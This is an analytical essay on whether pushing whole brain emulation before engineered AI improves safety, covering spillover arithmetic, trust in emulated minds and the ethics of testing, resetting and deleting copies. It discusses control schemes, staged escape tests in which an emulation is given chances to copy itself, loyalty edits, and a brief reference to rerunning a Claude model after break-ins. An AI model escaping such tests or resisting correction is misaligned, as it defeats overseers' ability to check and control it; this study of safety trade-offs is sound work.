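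Eth is not very worried about the arrival of emulations. The world already contains billions of human-level minds, and none has taken it over, so one more would be unlikely to do so at once. Brains also tolerate small faults, and their messy structure should make an emulation slow to improve. People would probably have time to stop a dangerous emulation, while an engineered AI might be far more capable than people from the start.

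Eth's main argument about the second transition is that a team of able, well-chosen emulations, thinking faster than any human, would be more likely than ordinary humans to build a safe AI, though the team might still fail.

This is convincing about the team's ability but less so about the outcome, because the team would have competitors with emulations of their own. Eth recognises this when discussing Hanson's forecast. The workers in Hanson's economy would be more patient and law-abiding than people today and would make fewer mistakes, all of which should help. But they would also face much fiercer competition, and firms might decide that safety was too expensive. Eth's comparison shows that P4 would be higher than P1 if the world were otherwise the same, but emulations would change the world a great deal.

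Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI would be the worst kind to develop first. Eth describes the relationship between safety and similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Engineered AI, the least brain-like, is moderately safe. Safety falls as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier and harder to align with any chosen set of values. It rises steeply once a machine is so close to a particular person that it shares that person's compassion. A project that aims for emulation but stops halfway would therefore produce something less safe than engineered AI.

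Eth therefore considers a push for emulation worthwhile provided that it makes emulation more likely to come first and engineered AI less likely to, without making neuromorphic AI more likely to. To meet this condition, Eth proposes developing nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside the cells and synapses of a living brain. Much of the brain's processing happens at that scale, so Eth thinks emulation probably needs these probes, while neuromorphic AI probably doesn't because its builders can fill gaps with artificial parts.

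The probes would also help builders of neuromorphic AI, and might let them overtake engineered AI. Eth replies that emulation and neuromorphic AI depend on the same science and so should arrive fairly close together, while engineered AI could arrive at a very different time. Speeding up both by a few years is therefore more likely to change which of them comes first than whether neuromorphic AI overtakes engineered AI. Suppose neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive in 2050 and emulation in 2053. If the probes sped up neuromorphic AI by two years and emulation by six, emulation would arrive in 2047, a year before neuromorphic AI.

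The reasoning is good, but it now counts against the strategy. If engineered AI arrives around 2030, the probes in this example would determine only which technology comes second. The probes would also still need to be developed, and most current plans for emulation try to do without them.

### How much spillover is too much

Eth's condition is stricter than it needs to be, because a push that sometimes produced neuromorphic AI could still be worthwhile if it produced emulations often enough. Some invented numbers show where the limit lies. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.70 if engineered AI comes first and 0.60 if neuromorphic AI does. If emulations come first, suppose people have a 0.90 chance of surviving their arrival and a 0.85 chance of surviving the engineered AI that follows. The chance of surviving both is

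0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765.

Without spillover, putting emulations first therefore improves the odds by 6.5 percentage points. Now let s be the share of cases in which the push leads to neuromorphic AI instead. The push breaks even when

0.765 × (1 − s) + 0.60 × s = 0.70,

which gives s = 0.065 / 0.165, or about 39 percent. If spillover happens more often than that, the push does more harm than good.

The limit depends heavily on the inputs. This table shows how the 39 percent changes if one of the four inputs is slightly lower or higher and the others stay the same.

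| Chance of surviving | Limit if 0.05 lower | Limit if 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered AI first (0.70) | 70% | 9% |
| The arrival of emulations (0.90) | 18% | 52% |
| Engineered AI after emulations (0.85) | 17% | 52% |
| Neuromorphic AI first (0.60) | 30% | 57% |

The answer depends most on the chance of surviving engineered AI if it came first. If that chance is 0.65, a funder could accept spillover in more than two cases out of three, but at 0.75 even one case in ten would be too many. Above 0.765, promoting emulation would be harmful even without spillover. The same is true if the chance of surviving the arrival of emulations is below about 0.82, or that of surviving the second transition is below about 0.78. Spillover stops mattering only if neuromorphic AI is no more dangerous than engineered AI.

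Nobody can estimate any of these chances to within 0.05, so two reasonable people could use this method and reach opposite conclusions. The method is still useful for finding where they disagree. Bostrom and Eth, for example, have similar opinions of neuromorphic AI, but Eth is much more confident that emulations would help with the second transition.

The example also assumes that the push always changes something. In practice, engineered AI might well come first regardless. Let e be the chance that the push puts emulations first when engineered AI would otherwise have won, and n the chance that it puts neuromorphic AI first instead. The change in the chance of survival is then

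0.065e − 0.10n.

The push leaves the chance of survival unchanged when n is 0.65 times e, the same limit as before. But if engineered AI is far ahead, e and n are both small. If e is 1 percent and n is 3 percent, the push lowers the chance of survival by about a quarter of a percentage point. If n is instead half a percent, the push raises it by less than a fiftieth of a point.

Emulation first would probably also require a long wait, since engineered AI seems to be nearly 20 years ahead. Other disasters could happen in that time. Sandberg guessed in 2011 that the risk of a global disaster was between 0.1 and 1 percent a year, based largely on nuclear near misses. Some estimates put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three, and one such crisis in 66 years works out at about 0.5 percent a year. Over 20 years at that rate, the chance of avoiding disaster is

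0.995^20 ≈ 0.90.

Multiplying this by 0.765 gives 0.69, slightly worse than letting engineered AI come first. At 0.1 percent a year, the result is about 0.75, and putting emulation first is still better. The higher figure probably overstates the risk, because many global disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild. A 20-year wait would also give researchers more time to make engineered AI safe, but a moratorium would do that even if nobody used the time to build emulations.

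### The case that emulation research does harm by default

The likelihood of spillover is thus a main question for a funder, and specialists have not agreed on it. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, notes the concern that emulation neuroscience could make AI more capable without making it safer, but records no consensus. It presents emulation as a possible answer to unsafe AI only if general AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and that effort would not create other risks.

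Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have since argued that emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely. They accept that a faithful human emulation would be extremely valuable, but object that researchers would have to produce many partial emulations first, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over several days. Any partial results that showed real progress would be powerful enough for AI companies to use, and those companies are better equipped than neuroscience laboratories to turn a new idea into a working system. It is also much easier to reproduce some of the brain's abilities in a computer than all of them, so most projects would stop at the harmful partial stage.

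Supporters of emulation have suggested several ways around this. One is to do all the work in a single closed project, but the critics doubt that anyone could keep such a large and varied effort secret for the many years it would take. Another is to copy the brain without trying to understand it, so that there would be no general principles to leak. This would be possible in theory with a perfect scanner and an enormous computer, but the proposals for making emulation practical depend on finding out which details can be left out, which requires understanding the brain.

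A project could also leave out the rules by which neurons learn, since AI developers would want those most. The result might behave like a person for a minute or so, but could not form lasting memories or work out anything new over an afternoon. The critics think it would be about as useful as a current language model, which may understate its usefulness, since an owner could restart it for every short task. But it could not spend years on a hard problem, and the case for putting emulations first depends on having researchers who can.

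Another shortcut is to use machine learning where the biology is unknown, training an artificial component until the whole system performs well. The critics see this as the worst option. Such training tends to produce something that works, but not necessarily in the way the human brain does. The resulting system might resemble its original for half a minute and then gradually become something else, because it would not learn as a human does. AI companies would also learn from it how to turn an incomplete emulation into a capable machine.

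Partial emulations will almost certainly come before complete ones, because anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy part of one. The critics have a weaker case that these partial results would be worth much to AI developers, since AI has taken very little from neuroscience in recent years. They reply that neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer much, which may be true but makes their prediction hard to test.

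An emulated mouse illustrates the disagreement. Some supporters of emulation say that a mouse could run for any length of time without becoming dangerous. Critics agree, but worry that a developer could take the model of the mouse's cortex, make it thousands of times larger and train it as companies now train language models. Nobody knows whether that would work. If it did, the first successful mouse emulation would be the best warning that human emulation was coming, but it would also reveal more about how to build engineered AI than any other step toward human emulation.

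### Whether connectomics is an exception

Defenders of brain mapping, or connectomics, accept most of this argument but think it doesn't apply to their own field. In their view, the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and the cortex seems to use much the same method throughout. A laboratory that wanted to discover the method could study one small piece of tissue on an ordinary grant. Researchers have already done thousands of studies of that kind, so a map of the whole brain would add little.

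A whole-brain map would add much more about the structures beneath the cortex, where Marblestone and Payne also hope to find clues about how to train AI. A few thousand distinct groups of neurons there control drives such as hunger and the need for company. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups in detail each year, so if there are 2,000, characterising them all would take 200 years. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study first. AI companies have mostly ignored such drives because they can build capable systems without them.

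The critics rely partly on the track record of the many people who have said their research would speed up AI a little and make it much safer. They think the results have generally been bad and that funders could not tell the good projects from the harmful ones, so they want much better evidence than a plausible argument. The defenders think it is a mistake to dismiss an argument because other people have made bad ones, and that almost any useful safety research carries some risk of speeding up AI.

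People disagree about this because they disagree about what safety research can achieve. Someone who thinks the best hope is to delay general AI for as long as possible will object to even a small acceleration, while someone who expects it to arrive anyway will accept one if it improves the chance of knowing how to make general AI safe.

The defenders have the stronger argument about the maps, since what the maps would reveal about learning seems to be available already from small samples. But this gives little support to the emulation-first strategy, because an emulation also needs the learning rules, which are the part that everyone in the debate regards as risky. A funder could reasonably pay for connectomics to help with the safety of engineered AI while refusing to pay for the rest of what emulation needs. The winning project at the 2023 workshop was of the less risky sort, according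 to Foresight Institute. It compared methods for scanning brain tissue and won $3,000.

### An estimate of one day

The 2026 forum memo on emulation and the AI transition tries to put a number on spillover. It asks how much sooner general AI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research, and multiplies two fractions. The first is neuroscience's share of progress in AI, for which the central guess is 3 percent. The second is the size of the investment compared with a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, about 7 percent. For each year of AI progress, this gives

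0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days.

The full range is 0.2 to 4 days. The 3 percent figure is based mainly on history. Neuroscience had some influence on early neural networks, but hardly any on the improvements of the past five years. Even the best example, a type of image-recognition network that took ideas from the visual cortex, relied on a shortcut that no real brain could use. The AI industry also spends perhaps fifty times as much on research as the relevant parts of neuroscience do, which would be strange if neuroscience were an important source of progress.

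Another way to estimate the first fraction gives a more worrying result. Suppose neuroscience has a 20 percent chance each decade of finding something that brings AI forward by five years. On average, this brings AI forward by one year per decade, or 10 percent, which raises the estimate to between two and three days.

An average can be misleading here. A 1 in 2,000 chance of bringing general AI forward by five years also averages about one day, but most people would regard it as a different sort of risk from the certain loss of a day. The critics would add that the calculation treats emulation research as ordinary neuroscience. An ordinary grant might teach AI developers nothing, but they could use the brain's learning rules if an emulation project found them. The estimate is probably about right for a project that fails and too low for one that comes close to success.

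It also covers a fairly small sum. At the same rate, a $10 billion programme would bring AI forward by about 80 days, roughly the waiting period Amodei wants between generations of AI models. An emulation programme large enough to have much chance of success could therefore cancel out one of those waits. This would be a real drawback, but hardly a decisive one if the programme brought a large benefit.

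Others are already looking for the brain's learning method. Flourish, a company that has reportedly raised $500 million, employs neuroscientists who hope to discover what they call the brain's core algorithm. If it succeeds, an emulation project will have much less left to reveal, and even the critics think racing to complete an emulation might then make sense.

### Spillover after language models

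When Bostrom and Eth wrote, neuromorphic AI was a serious candidate to arrive first, because nobody knew whether engineers could reach human-level AI without borrowing heavily from the brain. Progress in language models has made it much less doubtful that they can, since it has come mostly from more data, more computing power and better training. While progress continues this way, emulation research is very unlikely to make neuromorphic AI arrive first.

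Spillover from emulation research could still improve engineered AI. A person learns a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, and keeps learning throughout life. If the research revealed how, AI companies could add the method to their existing systems. The resulting models might be more capable but also stranger, which is Eth's worry about the middle of the curve. But these companies are advancing quickly without such help, so the extra danger is modest.

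The same change has removed most of the benefit of promoting emulation. Bostrom thought promoting it made more sense if emulation and engineered AI were likely to arrive close together, and they no longer are. In the earlier formula, both e and n have fallen almost to zero. Spillover therefore matters less to a funder's decision today, because promoting emulation would not work even without it.

A moratorium on engineered AI would make both chances matter again. Emulations could then arrive first, and according to the forum memo, nearly all of their possible value lies in this situation. But a moratorium would also make spillover more dangerous, because brain research might be the main source of new ideas about machine intelligence. If a new learning method needed only a tenth as much computing power, the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could do in six months what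 would otherwise take about five years.

A treaty that allowed emulation research would therefore have to restrict some parts of it more than others. Governments could let laboratories scan and map brains fairly freely but put work on how neurons learn under the same restrictions as AI research. This would reduce spillover into AI, but it would delay the least understood part of emulation. It would also conflict with the advice to finish neuron models early, although the delay would do less harm if the treaty stopped computing power from growing too.

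The critics also see a contradiction in the hope that emulations could protect people from engineered AI. They say an emulation would need some ability that engineered AI lacked. If brains contain such an ability, AI developers would get it first from partial emulations. Otherwise, AI will outperform emulations when they arrive. Supporters can reply that they want emulations for their values and judgement, which AI developers could not get from a model of a few neurons. This is a fair answer during a moratorium, when an emulation would not have to compete with anything much cleverer than itself. Without a moratorium, a trustworthy emulation could give good advice about a more capable AI but would have little power to stop it.

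## Whether emulations can be trusted, and what is owed to them

Almost everything supporters hope emulations would do, from guarding dangerous experiments to supervising engineered AI, depends on whether people can trust them. Some of that trust would come from knowing the original person. The rest would come from testing copies, resetting them and deleting the ones that failed, which may be a terrible way to treat somebody.

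### Why people might trust a copy

The simplest argument for trust is that an emulation of a human brain should have human values from the start. A faithful emulation of a good nurse, for example, would care whether patients lived without being trained to. Developers of engineered AI have to instil values by training, which can produce reward-seeking instead. Foresight Institute's report on its 2023 workshop describes emulation as a possible source of software that is aligned with people simply because it copies their brains. Feygin and colleagues report that many scientists expect to be able to understand an emulation, limit its power and give it goals that the original person already valued.

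People also have long experience of one another. For this reason, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, see an advantage in building "familiar human-like intelligence". A bank might require two signatures on a large payment, for example, because everybody knows that a person can be tempted. The rule should work for emulated clerks too, unless they are copies of the same person, because both copies might accept the same bribe.

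However, Mineault and colleagues would copy only selected features of human minds, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. They point out that people wage war, favour their own families and parties, and fall for manipulation, and that a straightforward copy of a whole mind would have the same faults. This is a reasonable research programme, but much of the argument from familiarity no longer applies, because nobody has experience of a mind with only the cooperative parts. It could also produce neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom and Eth consider the worst kind to develop first.

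On feasibility, both documents are now mainly a record of what people expected. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years, using a one-year scan costing less than $100 million. Another group there thought a complete model that included the brain's non-neuronal cells would take 50 years. More than three years later, nobody has emulated even a fly. Mineault and colleagues judged in 2024 that detailed brain simulation was probably many years away and would use computers very inefficiently, which still seems right.

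### How a copy could go wrong

The forum memo compares a flawed emulation to a long-term drug user, but some patients with Parkinson's disease are a more precise comparison. They become compulsive gamblers while taking dopamine-like drugs, and often recover when a doctor changes the prescription. An emulation whose simulated dopamine receptors were slightly too sensitive might develop the same habit, even if it had passed every interview on its first morning. A patient can lose a house to gambling and still be good at accountancy, which is a reason to doubt supporters' expectation that a copy able to do skilled work must be nearly right in other ways too.

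Modellers could get much of the brain's chemistry wrong. At the Foresight workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet argued that emulation plans overlook glia, the non-neuronal cells that he said make up 80 percent of the cells in the cortex. Barry Bentley reported that a synapse joins only about 1 percent of the pairs of roundworm neurons that are active together. Engineers could adjust an emulation until it behaved normally, but they would know this only for the situations they had tested.

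Even a perfect copy would soon be in a position no human has been in. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years. An emulation would pass that age in about 24 calendar years at five times human speed, and in about six weeks at a thousand times. Psychologists have no evidence about what people are like at 300. The evidence about power is not reassuring, since many rulers behaved well until nobody could remove them. An owner could keep emulations slow or replace each one before it grew old, but slow emulations lose much of their value, and replacing an emulation means ending it.

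Editing adds a further difficulty. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims about how humans and machine minds might live together, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that anyone with exact copies of a mind can experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the results against every other copy. Some edits would also make an emulation want to keep them. For example, an emulation that a ministry had edited to be loyal would not want the loyalty removed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version watch the effects of an edit and veto it. This would help, but the same early version would have to judge every edit. If each version judged only the next, a hundred small approved edits could produce someone the original would have found appalling.

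Engineered models have a clear advantage because researchers already have them and can test them as often as they like. After the break-ins, for example, Anthropic reran a Claude model from many points in its transcript. A running emulation would also be software, so researchers could in principle record everything inside it and rerun it in the same way. But they would be putting a person through the same false situation repeatedly and wiping their memory each time.

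A faithful emulation of a well-chosen person would probably deserve more trust than an engineered system of equal power that had passed the same tests. But the earliest emulations are the least likely to be faithful, and a damaged one might seem normal for weeks. They would need a great deal of testing, so the moral objections to testing matter most for these early emulations, which are also the ones safety would depend on first.

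### Animals, consent and deletion

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his principle that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg does not claim to know that software can suffer, but in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he calls the policy "better safe than sorry" and suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

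These precautions would sometimes defeat the purpose of the experiment. An emulated mouse that cannot feel pain is no use for testing a painkiller, and removing a system from a brain makes the emulation less faithful. Virtual animals would also not spare real ones at first. The io9 article *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports from one of Sandberg's talks that researchers will probably need laboratory animals to make emulations accurate enough to replace those animals.

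The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would not start building conscious machines at all. In a passage that io9 quotes, he compares the first ones to infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental deficits for research. He argues that the machines would suffer from their defects and that no ethics committee would include anyone to represent them. The comparison fits early emulations well, because most of them would be failures.

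Human emulation raises moral problems even before the emulation is switched on. Sandberg likens a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A volunteer can consent to that risk, but the copy also bears the consequences. If a flawed scan produced a brain-damaged emulation, Sandberg thinks its makers would have a duty to care for it. Switching it off would be wrong wherever it would be wrong to let an equivalent human patient die, so a project might end up with many "patients" who could neither recover nor help improve the technology.

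At the forum memo's central figure of $40,000 an hour, keeping one such patient running all year would cost about $350 million. The alternative is to pause the emulation and store it until somebody can repair it. Sandberg is unsure whether this would be permissible. Storage seems much better than deletion, since a stored emulation feels nothing and may still have a future, but a promise to revive it means little unless somebody has set aside the money.

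Deletion is harder to judge than death. Sandberg says that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation destroyed and then restored from last night's backup loses only a day, which Sandberg calls a partial death. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) goes further, arguing that if other copies exist, deleting one seems "at worst like property damage". On this view, biological people have a different status because nobody may ever be able to back them up.

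That is a fair description of deleting a copy that has just started, but a poor one of deleting a copy that has been running for ten years and has friends the backup has never met. It also does not account for pain, because restoring a mind from a backup does not undo what the deleted copy felt.

To settle whether software can suffer, Sandberg proposes building a human emulation and asking it. The answer would be informative only if nobody had trained the emulation to give it.

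### Emma

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the measures developers use to align a system could seriously wrong it if it has moral standing. Their main example is Emma, a fictional emulation that a company called OpenMind builds in 2080. Emma begins as an average of brain scans from thousands of volunteers and passes through states resembling dreams or psychosis before she can think coherently. In the safety tests that follow, OpenMind lets her believe she has escaped into the real world and gives her apparent opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, OpenMind erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. She goes through about ten million subjective years of this, over nearly two calendar years, before OpenMind releases her on a limited basis.

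Nobody could do this on today's hardware. If the world's AI chips could run 2,000 emulations at five times human speed, the emulations would together accumulate 20,000 subjective years in two calendar years, or 1/500 of Emma's total. That is still 250 human lifetimes, and Bradley and Saad's argument doesn't depend on the exact amount.

They list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, and say it would have to avoid or justify every one. One is destruction, since OpenMind routinely deletes whole copies. The company might plead self-defence, but many of the deleted copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and any danger from the later ones exists only because OpenMind created them. Another is deception. OpenMind needs to know how Emma would act when free, so it has to convince her that she is free when she isn't. A third is brainwashing. If Emma comes to believe that humans should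 not dominate AI, OpenMind removes the belief. The other seven concern her creation, suffering, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunted abilities and lack of political rights.

The problem remains even if we doubt that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to give at least a 50 percent chance that she is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that her interests match an ordinary human's. Even at 1 percent, ten million years of mistreatment amounts to 100,000 expected years.

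Giving Emma pleasure would not make up for how OpenMind treats her. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose. Making a later copy happy would not compensate an earlier one either, just as a gift to a stranger does not compensate the victim of a theft. If OpenMind instead shaped Emma to want everything that happens to her, it would have to do so through the same long training that needs justifying, and she would still deserve a chance to reflect on her values and change them.

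Companies are more likely to say that mistreating Emma is the lesser evil, because otherwise a less careful rival would get there first or an unsafe emulation would escape. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons like this, they create the race they all fear. The lesser-evil defence is fairly strong once a dangerous mind exists, since somebody has to contain it, but it is much weaker as a reason for creating one.

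### What a volunteer could agree to

Bradley and Saad object that Emma cannot consent to the process that gives her the ability to consent. The best reply is that she is an unusually hard case because she is not a copy of anyone. A volunteer could agree before the scan to terms that might allow staged temptations without warning, require the project to reveal the truth afterwards, and limit how much memory it could erase. Psychologists already deceive volunteers and explain later, and some police forces test their own officers with staged bribes. A faithful copy would remember agreeing and would understand the reasons. If the project had chosen the volunteer well, there would also be few values to correct and much less need for brainwashing.

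This reply makes fidelity more important, since a faithful copy would be both safer and easier to treat decently. It does little for damaged copies, which would need the most correction and be least able to hold anyone to the agreement. It also wouldn't help if the first emulations were composites, as Schons expects, because there would be no single person to ask.

Copies would also need the right to withdraw their consent. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without consenting. But they warn that consent does not reliably protect machine minds, because an exploited workforce could be filled with copies of one unusually compliant person, much as in Hanson's forecast. A project that let copies withdraw would have a similar incentive to choose volunteers who would never do so.

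Bradley and Saad tentatively propose several remedies. The most complete is a global moratorium on more advanced deep learning and emulation systems until people have an adequate plan for both alignment and ethical treatment. Short of that, governments could prohibit designs that show the main signs of consciousness, fund research into which systems have moral interests, and give those systems legal protection. They could also tax mistreatment. The tax would be calculated by multiplying how strongly a system shows signs of moral standing by how bad its treatment would be if it had that standing. If a system were halfway up both scales, the tax would be a quarter of the maximum. Governments wouldn't have to wait for philosophers to agree before imposing the tax, but a rich company might pay it and continue the mistreatment.

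### Control at the copies' expense

Some arithmetic shows how directly safety and decent treatment conflict. Suppose a project wants to be 95 percent confident that a copy would accept a bribe less than once in a thousand times. It needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, because

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

Each test requires a copy that believes the bribe is real. If 3,000 copies are tested for a day each, they will spend more than eight years in total being deceived, and the project will then have to delete, store or release them. Shulman's scheme of resetting copies to keep them loyal would continue the deletions for as long as the copies worked.

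Treating the copies more kindly means the project gives up some control. If it warns them that they may face tests, they may behave well only because they suspect a test. If it runs 300 tests instead of 3,000, it can rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. If it releases the tested copies, it has 3,000 more emulations to house and govern.

Bostrom and Shulman's most useful suggestion is to save a mind's state instead of deleting it, so that people can limit its freedom now and compensate it when the danger has passed. They would extend this even to misaligned AIs, which they think may deserve compensation for being restricted for public safety. For today's most advanced AIs, they suggest spending around 0.1 percent of the running budget on storage. At two cents a gigabyte, saving the two million gigabytes in the forum memo's central estimate would cost $40,000, the same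 as running an emulation for an hour. A 0.1 percent budget would therefore pay for one full save every thousand hours, so an owner who reset an emulation every hour could keep only one version in a thousand. Storing only the differences between copies would probably be much cheaper.

Storing an emulation largely avoids the objection that it has been wrongfully destroyed. It does nothing about deception or suffering, and it leaves the stored person entirely dependent on whoever holds the file. Chomanski (2022) examines this dependence in *Sims and Vulnerability* with a thought experiment. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child, but will also implant a device that lets one man alter the child's personality or kill the child by pressing a button. Accepting the offer would be permissible in a world where everyone always acted justly and monstrous in one where everyone was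 cruel. Chomanski concludes that whether it is right to create an emulation depends on the institutions that restrain its keepers, and favours several competing institutions over a single central one. An emulation that can move to another host is less dependent on the first.

This advice is good for emulations but hard to reconcile with an emulation-first strategy, which works best when one careful project has a long lead and tight control. An emulation in that project has nowhere else to go. The project could give its emulations an independent advocate, limit how often it resets them and let them retire, but only by accepting a greater chance of losing control. On the earlier illustrative survival figures, even a modest loss of control could make promoting emulation harmful.

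The licence for scanning a person could cover some of these matters by requiring consent to specified kinds of test, a fund for damaged copies, and storage instead of deletion. By the time emulations could lobby for such terms, it would be too late for the first of them.

### How far this applies to engineered AI

Bradley and Saad extend their argument to Antony, an imagined successor of today's models who learns continually, has a body with sensors, and shares information among the parts of his mind through a central hub. According to one leading scientific theory, such a hub is enough for consciousness. Antony's moral standing is less certain than Emma's, but if he has any, his developers will find it harder to avoid wronging him. People know roughly what hurts a copied human, whereas Antony might suffer in ways nobody can imagine and yet be indifferent to deletion.

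Bostrom and Shulman, writing with GPT-3 in mind, say that the AI training of the time would be "extremely unethical if used on humans", because it involves killing, replacement, deception and manipulation without consent. They considered it unclear whether the AI of that time was conscious to any degree. Today's models are far more capable, which makes the question more pressing but doesn't answer it. There are also many more of them than there would be early emulations. If an emulation has a 90 percent chance of moral standing and an engineered system has a 1 percent chance, mistreating 90 engineered systems wrongs as many minds, in expectation, as mistreating one emulation.

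Developers of engineered AI can try to build systems without the features that seem to matter morally, and design control could require them to. A system like Bengio's Scientist AI, which answers questions and pursues no goals of its own, might be both safer and less likely to have interests that anyone could violate. Emulation projects lack this option because a faithful human emulation would have whatever gives its original moral standing. A rule against building minds with that standing would therefore prohibit human emulation altogether.

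When developers are unsure whether a model has interests, preserving it after retirement is an inexpensive precaution. Many conversations run on the same trained weights, so a company can keep those weights and the users' inputs and, in principle, reconstruct individual conversations later. The company could then treat the models better if they turn out to have interests, but preserving them would not excuse making them suffer in the meantime.

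## How to divide money and effort between the two priorities

Storing a retired AI model costs a company very little. Most other measures in this debate cost more and compete for money, skilled people and politicians' attention. A funder can separately fund speeding up emulation, preparing for it, and controlling engineered AI.

The options differ enormously in cost. Preparing for emulation mainly requires lawyers, economists and security researchers, and employing twenty of them at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year. Speeding it up requires laboratories, and a serious attempt would cost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone scanned a person. Work on controlling engineered AI could use far more money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that in most of the scenarios modelled, it would be worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP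 a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations counted for nothing. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year.

An argument for one option may not support another. Someone who thinks emulations would be dangerous has reason to prepare for them but not to speed up their development. Shulman pointed out in an online discussion that emulation could be the most likely route to survival and still not be the best use of the next dollar.

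### What $100 million of early research might buy

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates how much spending $100 million on emulation research now would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The estimate covers only speeding up emulation. djbinder, the author, assumes that the money helps only if governments impose a moratorium after AGI arrives and researchers then build emulations before the moratorium collapses.

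The first step is to estimate how much time the money would save. djbinder guesses that everything the field does before AGI would shorten the later project by only half a month to three months, because capable AI would redo most of the work. If AGI is five years away, other funders will have spent about $250 million by then, and the whole field will have saved about a month. A funder who adds $100 million would account for roughly 30 percent of that, or 0.3 months.

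Those nine days matter only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. Let h be the chance each month that the moratorium collapses, T the number of months it takes to build an emulation, and Δ the number of months saved. The probability that the saving makes a difference is about

hΔ × e^(−hT).

The second factor is the chance that the moratorium lasts T months, and hΔ is the chance that it collapses in the short gap between the earlier and later arrival dates. If h is very small, the emulations arrive in time anyway, and if it is large, the moratorium collapses long before they are ready. The probability is highest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium can be expected to last exactly as long as the project takes. With a project of 12 months, it is then

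Δ / (eT) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 percent.

Nobody can count on such convenient timing, so djbinder uses 0.3 percent. The formula gives about that figure for a moratorium with an expected duration of either three and a half months or seven and a half years.

The remaining inputs are guesses about politics and usefulness. djbinder gives a 10 percent chance that copies of trusted people would offer a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply, and a 10 percent chance that the world would manage a moratorium in that case. If both are true, having emulations in time lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.) The $100 million therefore buys

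0.003 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points,

which is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

Smaller grants do better by this measure because the first dollars save the most time. A $10 million grant would save 0.15 months and achieve 1.5 basis points per billion, which djbinder thinks might be worth funding. A $1 billion programme would save half a month and achieve only 0.05. The field is also too small to use a billion dollars quickly, since hiring, training and building laboratories take years, so djbinder expects almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. That is hard to reconcile with the quarter of a month that the same model gives when AGI is three years away, and it makes the estimate look too high if Hassabis and Legg are right about timing.

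### What the answer depends on

The two 10 percent guesses affect the result more than any assumption about microscopes or neurons. This table shows the basis points per billion dollars for the $100 million grant when those guesses change and everything else stays the same.

| Chance that emulations would be useful | 1% chance of a moratorium | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
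| 10% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance would think the grant 25 times as good as djbinder does, while someone who gives each a 1 percent chance would think it a hundredth as good. This disagreement is mostly about international politics and whether a trusted human mind could do anything that a well-tested AI could not, so better neuroscience would do little to settle it.

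The assumption of a 12-month project also needs examining. It depends on help from superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a moratorium that starts before such AI exists. Human researchers might then need 20 years. Money spent now would go further in that case, because no later AI would make the work obsolete. Emulation research currently receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, so $100 million is several years' funding. Suppose it brought emulation forward by two years out of 20. The best possible figure would then be

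24 / (2.718 × 240) ≈ 3.7 percent,

and with the other inputs unchanged, the grant would achieve about 3.7 basis points per billion. But the moratorium would need an expected life of 20 years. With an expected life of five years, the figure falls to about 0.7 percent, still more than twice the one djbinder uses. A moratorium lasting decades is also less likely than one lasting a year or so, and the 10 percent guess would have to fall accordingly. An early moratorium therefore improves the case for emulation research, but probably by less than the 3.7 suggests.

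### Comparing emulation research with control

The model does not subtract any harm from spillover. djbinder separately estimates that $100 million would bring general AI forward by about a day, and calls this negligible. A day is very little, but so is the 0.03 basis points from which the harm would be subtracted.

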